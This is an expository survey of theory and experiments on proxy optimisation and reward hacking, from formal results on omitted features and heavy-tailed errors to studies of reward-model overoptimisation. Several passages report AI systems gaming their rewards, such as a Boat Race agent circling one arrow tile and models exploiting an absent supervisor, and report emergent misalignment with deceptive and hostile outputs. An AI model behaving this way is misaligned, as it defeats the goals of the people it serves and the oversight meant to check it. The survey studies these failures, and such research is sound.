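The results on error costs and fairness hold even if nobody tries to raise a score. A proof that optimising a metric tends to defeat its purpose must also describe the optimisation. Most such proofs compare true utility, which measures how good an outcome is for the people who set the task, with proxy utility, which a system maximises in its place. Nobody needs to write down the true utility function. The proof assumes that it exists and has certain properties, then shows what happens to true utility as proxy utility rises.

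### Features that the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of features that a person values. More of any feature is better, but each one uses up part of a budget that is too small to maximise them all. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step, staying within the budget, until the proxy is as high as possible.

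They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the budget, which the robot could spend on a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process can't have finished. The argument works for any search method.

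Their example is a system that ranks posts or videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so true utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four features to sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer builds the proxy from revenue and engagement alone.

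Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and no feature can fall below 0. True utility is then 18. Suppose also that the system raises revenue and engagement together, first using the spare budget and then taking equally from diversity and well-being. True utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1.

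The proof only works if the proxy can always improve when more of the budget becomes available. Many scores in AI have a maximum. For example, once a program passes all its tests, making it less readable can't raise its score. The program may still be unreadable, but this theorem gives no reason to expect that.

### From neglect to harm

Reducing a feature to its floor may do little harm, since the feature may hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that, for every level of utility, however low, the states that are within budget and at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world ever further in one direction eventually exceeds the budget or takes utility below that level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, provided that the floor under a neglected feature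 is low enough.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines this condition using a world with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x+y$, neither feature can be negative, and the budget is

$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

The best state has $x=y=\log_2 10\approx 3.32$, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so suppose somebody maximises happiness alone. Beauty falls to 0, which leaves $2^x=19$, so happiness and the total both end at about 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where the total is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where the total is 4. Near the end, gaining another 0.01 of happiness reduces beauty by about 0.19.

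Neth, a philosopher, thinks the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. The condition holds in this example, yet the person who started at (2, 2) benefits from maximising the proxy. The theorem shows only that the result would be terrible if beauty could fall far enough. If beauty could fall as low as −10, for instance, happiness would reach 4.32 and the total would be −5.68.

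The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we pass $x+y$ through an S-shaped curve that turns every total into a number between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and maximising happiness leads to the same poor result, but the compactness condition no longer holds. A condition that explains why proxies fail shouldn't depend on this change of scale.

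Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires every best possible state to keep at least one of the omitted features above its floor. Maximising the proxy sends all of them to their floors, so it can't produce a best possible state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for any starting point, while Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2).

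He illustrates the stronger condition with a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing many more papers may be worth some loss of significance per paper, but if the papers have no significance at all, no number of them will make up for it. This is plausible for research, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once we grant that nothing could compensate for losing the omitted feature, we only have to prove that optimisation will remove it. The condition is useful in practice because designers can ask, for each feature they leave out, whether anything could compensate for losing it.

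The proof that omitted features fall to their minimum values also applies to a proxy that is merely correlated with the goal. If people care only about $x$ and the system maximises only $y$, then $x$ is the omitted feature. Even if $x$ and $y$ have risen together in the past, the system will take resources from $x$ when increasing $y$ requires them.

### Changing the proxy or stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can avoid the problem by holding every omitted feature constant. In Neth's example, a robot starting at (3, 3) would then raise happiness to 3.58 and stop, bringing the total to 6.58. In practice, the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that its designer could not write down.

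They also consider letting a person change the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of a feature the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before anyone can intervene. In the worst case, the best the person can do is switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can keep choosing a proxy made up of the features that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and each short round of optimisation will do some good. If the robot can also hold everything else constant, the person can eventually reach the best possible state by having it shift resources from the features that add the least utility per unit to those that add the most.

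Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps somewhat, but they may all miss the same feature. Having consistent preferences, as decision theory recommends, isn't enough either, because a system can consistently pursue something terrible.

He has more hope for a modest rule, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. People need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult when harm takes years to appear or has several possible causes. The rule also requires an AI system that lets people switch it off. Neth compares the utility lost by using a proxy with the utility given up to find out what really matters. In his example, maximising happiness yields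 2.39 units less utility than the best state, so learning the true utility function and maximising it instead would be worthwhile if the learning used up less than 2.39 units.

### Could a better score ever mean a worse result?

Neth's conditions concern the result when optimisation ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether an improvement of any size in the proxy could make the true result worse. They compare policies, rules for choosing an action in each situation, and call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

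If a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally isn't hackable, as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean, because any set that scores higher than another on the proxy contains at least as many rooms.

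That changes if the robot can choose at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy reward of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen has 0. But the owner gets 0.5 clean rooms on average from the first policy and one from the second.

The general proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If $F_\pi(s,a)$ is that frequency for policy $\pi$, with later visits usually counting for less, the expected total reward is

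$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a).$$

We can therefore picture each policy as a point and each reward function as a direction in which reward increases. If the true reward and the proxy point in different directions, there is some direction in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls. A policy that gives every action some chance has room for a small step in any direction, so a step this way leads to a policy that scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The only exceptions are when either reward is the same for every policy, or when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

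This result depends on which policies are available, so it does not prove that every imperfect proxy is hackable, as people sometimes say. The proof covers the set of all policies that may choose actions at random. It also covers some smaller sets that developers might hope would be safer, such as the policies whose reward is close to the maximum, or those that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. The proof applies to these two sets because they still leave room for small steps in every direction.

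With a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has some proxy that can't be hacked and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. This includes the set of all policies that never choose at random, if the environment has finitely many states and actions. But the proxy a designer thinks of may still be hackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy then ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same proxy would be unhackable. And if a finite set contains so many policies that they almost fill the space, an unhackable proxy must point in nearly the same direction as the true reward.

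Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. Their definition calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never reach those policies. A robot that learns to wash dishes might in principle do more good by solving climate change, but nobody expects it to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work should account for how likely training is to find each policy and how much true reward is lost.

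### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

A proxy can also fail because it contains errors. Suppose each candidate's score is $S=G+X$, where $G$ is how good the candidate really is and $X$ is an independent error. Let both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Given only the total, there is no reason to attribute more of it to one part than to the other, so on average half of a high score is real:

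$$\mathrm{E}[G\mid S=s]=\frac{s}{2}.$$

The highest-scoring of a thousand candidates will have a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The highest-scoring of a million will have a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. The winner's true value is always lower than its score, but searching more candidates still finds better ones. This holds even when the error has a larger variance than the goal. If its variance is nine times as large, the winner's true value is a tenth of its score, and it keeps growing as the search continues.

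Now give the error a heavy tail, which means that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example. It produces an error above 20 about once in 7,000 candidates, while a true value of even 10 practically never occurs. A candidate that scores 20 has therefore almost certainly benefited from a large error. To calculate its expected true value, let $p(s)$ be the density of scores. When $G$ is normal with variance 1,

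$$\mathrm{E}[G\mid S=s]=-\frac{d}{ds}\ln p(s).$$

For this error distribution, $p(s)$ falls roughly as $1/s^4$ at high scores, so the expected true value is about $4/s$, or 0.2 for a score of 20 and 0.04 for a score of 100. As scores rise from 0, the expected true value first increases and then falls back towards the average, so a person who searches hard enough ends up with a candidate barely better than one chosen at random.

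A candidate selected by a substitute score won't be worse on average than a random one if the score's error is independent of the candidate's true value. Whatever the pass mark, a better candidate is at least as likely to reach it as a worse one, so the average true value of those that pass can't be below the average for all candidates. Selection can do harm only if large overestimates are more common among worse candidates. A limited budget can produce this pattern, because the system raises the score by taking resources from things the score doesn't measure.

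*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi that generalises the comparison of tails. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates falls to zero and then turns negative. In the worst cases, the expected true value falls without limit. These results apply to particular families of distributions.

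Maier and colleagues think AI developers should expect the harmful case. Even a perfectly written objective wouldn't prevent it, because the model may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the optimum. Human preferences are also so complex that errors could grow along many dimensions that the objective doesn't constrain. Since nobody can calculate in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, they call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose systems.

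They argue, but do not prove, that the harmful case is a plausible default. They acknowledge that the relevant tails are unknowable, because nobody can write down the true goal. That is a reason for caution, but it also makes it hard to say how likely the harmful case is. A limit set without knowing where the danger begins might be too high to prevent harm or so low that it rules out useful systems.

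### How much information would a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy would have to contain before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. They study objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second understands the world very well but pursues an objective unrelated to human preferences, and it could rearrange the world in ways that leave little of value. They assume that the second agent does much worse than the first, and they call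 performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the two agents' performance.

To stay above the threshold, the proxy $\hat r$ must carry at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\middle\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

Here $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues an unrelated objective. The $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term measures the gap between that result and the threshold, treating each as the probability that a coin lands heads. It is large when safe outcomes are rare. The number $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If $p$ is tiny, identifying one safe outcome isn't much use, because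 the agent probably can't achieve it, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion. The $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term is then 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot to write by hand but little compared with the training data of large models. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software, where specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. So whether the requirement is impossible to meet depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

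The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This is a strong assumption, since anyone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can guess that a blackout in the next city is bad too. A second version of the theorem divides outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of groups needed would still be enormous. Real preferences probably lie between these two cases, in a range the proofs don't cover.

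Marklund and colleagues' other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. They model an agent with limited capability as one that maximises $\lambda$ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy, where $\lambda$ represents optimisation pressure. The result applies when there are several equally good starting policies, some of which may turn out to suit the actual world better than others. In that case, however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than its starting point.

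So a poor proxy can be useful if a system doesn't optimise it too hard. Developers already limit optimisation by penalising language models for moving too far from an earlier version and by stopping training early. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation pressure exist, not how to find them, and the improvement could be very small. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that many deployed models have stopped learning and aren't explicitly maximising anything, so it is an open question whether the danger applies to them.

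### When a wrong reward works better

In all these results, a difference between the proxy and the goal is harmful or at best harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors help a model learn. They study policy gradient, the usual family of reinforcement-learning methods for language models, which makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the model's current average.

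In the simplest version, the model's preference for an answer $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the answer, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the average reward. A common answer therefore changes faster than a rare one. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.3, and all other answers earn −1. The average reward is −0.44. The preference for the mediocre answer grows at a rate of 0.372, while the preference for the best answer grows at 0.0144, about 26 times more slowly. Soon the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best answer has become so rare that it takes a very long time to recover.

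Now suppose the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. Only the best answer then earns an above-average reward, so training moves towards it from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is initially rare enough. They assume a single question, a simplified model in which no two answers share features, and exact knowledge of how each change affects the average reward.

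This proxy is hackable in the sense that Skalse and colleagues define. One policy gives the best answer a tenth of the time and terrible answers otherwise, and the proxy ranks it above a policy that always gives the mediocre answer, although the second is much better under the true reward. Yet training on the proxy reaches the best answer sooner than training on the true reward. Both results hold because the proxy and the true reward rank the same answer highest, so the proxy's error affects only the route that training takes to that answer.

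Shang and colleagues also trained language models to satisfy two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb and meeting another requirement. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for satisfying one sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it satisfied both could then teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy at the start, both schemes usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

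They then tried to use the theory to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. A reward model is a trained model that scores answers, and developers usually judge one by how often it ranks two answers correctly. Ignoring mistakes that the theory classes as harmless usually improved the predictions, but their correlation with the actual results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory explains why counting errors is a poor way to judge a reward, but it doesn't yet provide a good method for doing so.

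### How soon, and for which tasks?

Neth points out that his results concern the long run and that the speed of failure depends on the path optimisation takes. In his example, suppose the system starts from (3, 3), raises happiness as far as the spare budget allows, and then gives up only as much beauty as it has to. When happiness reaches 4, beauty is down to 2 and the total is 6 again. By then the system has made 80% of the possible gain in happiness, and making the rest lowers the total by 1.75. A more wasteful system could lower the total from its first step. The theorem covers both systems but doesn't establish how long the last fifth of the gain would take.

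Testing a system may not reveal the danger in time either. With the heavy-tailed error described above, a team that scored 1,000 candidates would have an 87% chance of seeing no error above 20. A search through a million candidates would encounter about 136 such errors, and the candidate it selected would have one of the largest.

It is also hard to know which real tasks the proofs describe. A ranking system divides limited attention among posts, so more of one thing plausibly means less of another. But a program that sorts a list correctly doesn't have to give up anything to pass a better test, so its developers can often add the missing check. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues found curves in a reinforcement-learning experiment that resemble the rise and fall in his model. But neglected features, heavy-tailed errors and other causes could all produce that shape.

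## Training experiments with a flawed reward

Researchers can measure how a proxy fails by training a system on it while recording a second score, not used in training, that stands for the intended goal. They repeat the run with more optimisation pressure, by using a larger model, training for longer or choosing among more candidate answers. If the second score falls while the proxy rises, optimising the proxy is making the system worse at the intended goal. If both rise but the proxy rises faster, the system is still improving, but by less than the proxy suggests.

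### Larger agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They also wrote a true reward for each task and used it only to judge the trained agents.

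Some proxies were misweighted, meaning they included everything in the true reward but gave part of it too little weight. For example, a traffic reward might penalise sharp acceleration too lightly. Others used the wrong quantity to measure the right idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time. One proxy had too narrow a scope because it measured speed only near the point where cars join the motorway.

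Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it dropped abruptly at a certain size, when the agents switched to a different way of behaving.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a few cars that had to join a busy motorway, and its proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there, which raised the average. Suppose that 20 cars would all travel at 28 metres per second if one of them merged, but that the other 19 could travel at 30 if it stayed put. Leaving that car stationary raises the average to 28.5, even though it never joins the motorway. Testing only the small networks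 would not have revealed this problem.

In most of the tasks, the proxy reward and the true reward had a strong positive correlation even in agents that had learned to exploit the proxy, so checking for correlation would not have been enough to catch the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. They tested three detectors on five tasks, measuring how often each rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

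The effect of a flawed reward can depend on how optimization pressure is applied. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive overall. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. They took the point of view of a patient with little money. A richer patient might gladly pay for the lower risk and judge that the larger networks did better.

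Whether the COVID result was a failure is also disputable. The proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the verdict depends on how much weight a government should give to public anger. That leaves three proxies, all in traffic, where nearly everyone would agree that the larger agents did worse. The experiment shows that sudden failures can happen, but not how common they are, because it used nine proxies that researchers designed to be flawed.

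### The rise and fall of a reward model's score

Language models usually learn from a reward model, which is trained on a limited number of human judgements and so misjudges some answers. Researchers therefore don't have to plant flaws in it, but measuring the damage is expensive because people would have to judge many answers at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and recorded how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

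They used reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest.

To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed, and for best-of-$n$ selection it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

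$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly it bends downwards later.

For best-of-$n$ selection with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gold score is 1.6 at $d=2$, peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$, falls back to 1.6 at $d=8$ and returns to zero at $d=10$, where the optimisation has produced no net gain. These numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve, since reaching $d=5$ would take about 200 billion candidate answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

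The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently. It peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-$n$ curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to $d=0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

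Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-$n$ selection did for the same gain, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, so $d$ is not a universal unit of optimisation pressure. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead of $d$, the two methods looked much more alike.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than Pan and colleagues' results might suggest, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same $d$.

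They also tested the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so it limited the damage without raising the score the model could reach at a given distance from the starting model. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues think that most of the fall in the gold score occurs because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Independent, normally distributed errors would only make the gains smaller than the reward model's score suggested. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model might give high scores to answers so long that nobody would want to read them.

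Collecting new judgements during training should help with this cause. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model at $k$ equally spaced stages adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, using two stages instead of one would raise the score at $d=2.7$ from about 1.4 to 2.3. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same after each stage and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption.

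In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments as the true score.

Gao and colleagues name their use of a gold model in place of people as the main limitation of their work. If people prefer an answer that only looks right, the gold model will learn to score it higher too, and its score will rise as the answers become more misleading. They mention an earlier case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. The curves measure how far a proxy drifts from the judgements used to train it, so they omit any gap between those judgements and what people want.

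### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the best result that optimisation can reach. They study a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Given $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they prove that the average gain is at most

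$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. They also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve growth of the same form.

The formula implies that a developer should set the limit on KL divergence according to the amount of data, and that more data brings rapidly diminishing returns. If $p$ is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of at most 5.3, and a million support 9.9. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the highest possible gain by only 37%. Allowing more divergence than the data support can't raise it further. The theorem doesn't imply that the true reward will fall beyond this point, so it complements the earlier curves.

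Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and, for each of 128 new prompts, chose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that model don't show which of the two logarithmic formulas is correct. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer with the larger reward models when the preference labels contained no noise.

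The pattern also persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels. However, a formula generated the noise, and a model again supplied the true score. Aouad and colleagues also only approximated reinforcement learning, by giving more weight to high-scoring answers in a fixed collection, rather than using it to train a language model. Their rule therefore still needs a test with human preferences and actual reinforcement learning.

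### A wrong turn and a missing answer

Two other studies from 2026 trained language models on rewards with known gaps. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text. The originals are small puzzles from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. In some puzzles, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted.

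The experiments used four models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. After training on the observed reward, a clear gap appeared between the two rewards. Before training, there had been no comparable gap, and all four models had scored close to the minimum.

In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the two larger models, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0. An agent that completed laps could have earned about 50 observed points, so the models failed to maximise even the observed reward, because they found an easy source of points and stopped trying anything else. More thorough optimisation might have led to the intended behaviour.

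In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, the agent loses observed points for taking a short cut only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward penalises the short cut whether or not the supervisor is there. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with about 25 observed points and 10 hidden ones. The largest model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although Çağatan and Zhao had to stop its runs early to save money. Optimising the observed reward directly widened the gap between the two scores, but these models also scored higher on the hidden reward than they had before training.

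A third puzzle shows that a bad result doesn't always come from a bad proxy. In Island Navigation the observed and hidden rewards are the same, and the agent should reach a goal without entering the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because drowning ended the game quickly and avoided the one-point penalty for each further step. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, but the models seldom found it.

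Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways of making the models explore. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole games didn't help, nor did showing the models ten previous steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe shortcut but didn't prevent it. A small reward for random variation had no useful effect, and one ten times larger produced incoherent text.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a much cruder proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, not on whether the answer was right.

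On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50%, no better than chance, to 7%. Almost all of the fall came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no dropped from 90% to 11%, while the average length rose from 107 words to 193. Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, but they acknowledge a simpler explanation, that many answers may have been cut off. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. By the second half of training, the average response was 250 tokens long.

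Their proof that abstaining is optimal assumes that a response can have the same length, citations and legal terms with or without an answer. Two such responses get the same reward, so the proof doesn't explain why the model would leave out an answer at the end of a long response. It shows only that a long evasion gets a higher reward than a short answer. Testing the trained model with a higher length limit would help to distinguish a learned tendency not to answer from a lack of space.

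When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, but this figure is based on only about 35 answers. In a smaller test it was right once in five. The study used one model and one training run, so it provides little evidence on whether legal reasoning itself got worse. One advantage over the reward-model experiments is that the true score comes from labelled answers rather than from another model.

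Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a score to detect responses that merely looked expert. It depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so after training it was close to its maximum for both right and wrong responses.

### When cheating spreads to other tasks

In the legal and gridworld experiments, the researchers knew where the flaw was before training began. This makes the results easy to interpret, but the experiments reveal little about flaws that developers leave in by accident. Knowing where the flaw is also encourages researchers to look for damage only on the task that contains it.

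MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own products, and on synthetic documents written for the experiment. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model showed strong and consistent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in unrelated situations.

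In an earlier experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of insecure computer code, without any reward for cheating. The effects spread well beyond code, and the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that humans should be enslaved.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, suggests that a model trained on a flawed score may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. It could then look for weaknesses in other evaluators. This would explain why cheating spreads, but it is a hypothesis about what the model has learned, and a high reward on the original task can't confirm it.

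Reward hacking doesn't always spread to other behaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning alone. The model learned to cheat in some contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour changed very little beyond seeking easy success. The difference from Anthropic's result might be due to the synthetic documents, the choice of model or the environment. A fair comparison would change one of these at a time.

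If cheating spreads to other tasks, a flawed reward does much more harm than experiments on single tasks would indicate. Training with a checker that wrongly passes a few programs could change how a model behaves even when it isn't writing code. To detect this, researchers need a second score, measured on tasks unrelated to the one with the flawed reward.

### Wording as part of the specification

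A language model's specification includes its instructions as well as its reward. Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of instructions in Boat Race, using a large model that they hadn't trained on the puzzle. It earned −9 hidden points on average with no description of the goal, and 22 when they told it to complete laps. A related model that reasons at length before acting earned 48 without being told, so performance depended on the model as well as the instructions.

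The wording of a prompt can also change what a model learns from a reward, because reinforcement learning makes a rewarded answer more likely *given the prompt*. Suppose a model finds a short cut that passes an automatic check without doing the work. If the prompt asks for the work, rewarding the short cut teaches the model to disregard an instruction. If the prompt says that any way of passing is acceptable, the short cut follows the instruction. The model could therefore generalise differently in each case, even though the answer and the reward are identical.

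Researchers have used this idea in a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they ask for the bad behaviour during training and remove the request afterwards. Two papers with *Inoculation Prompting* in their titles report that this can suppress the behaviour when the model is in use. The reason may be that the model learns to behave that way on request, rather than simply learning to do it more often.

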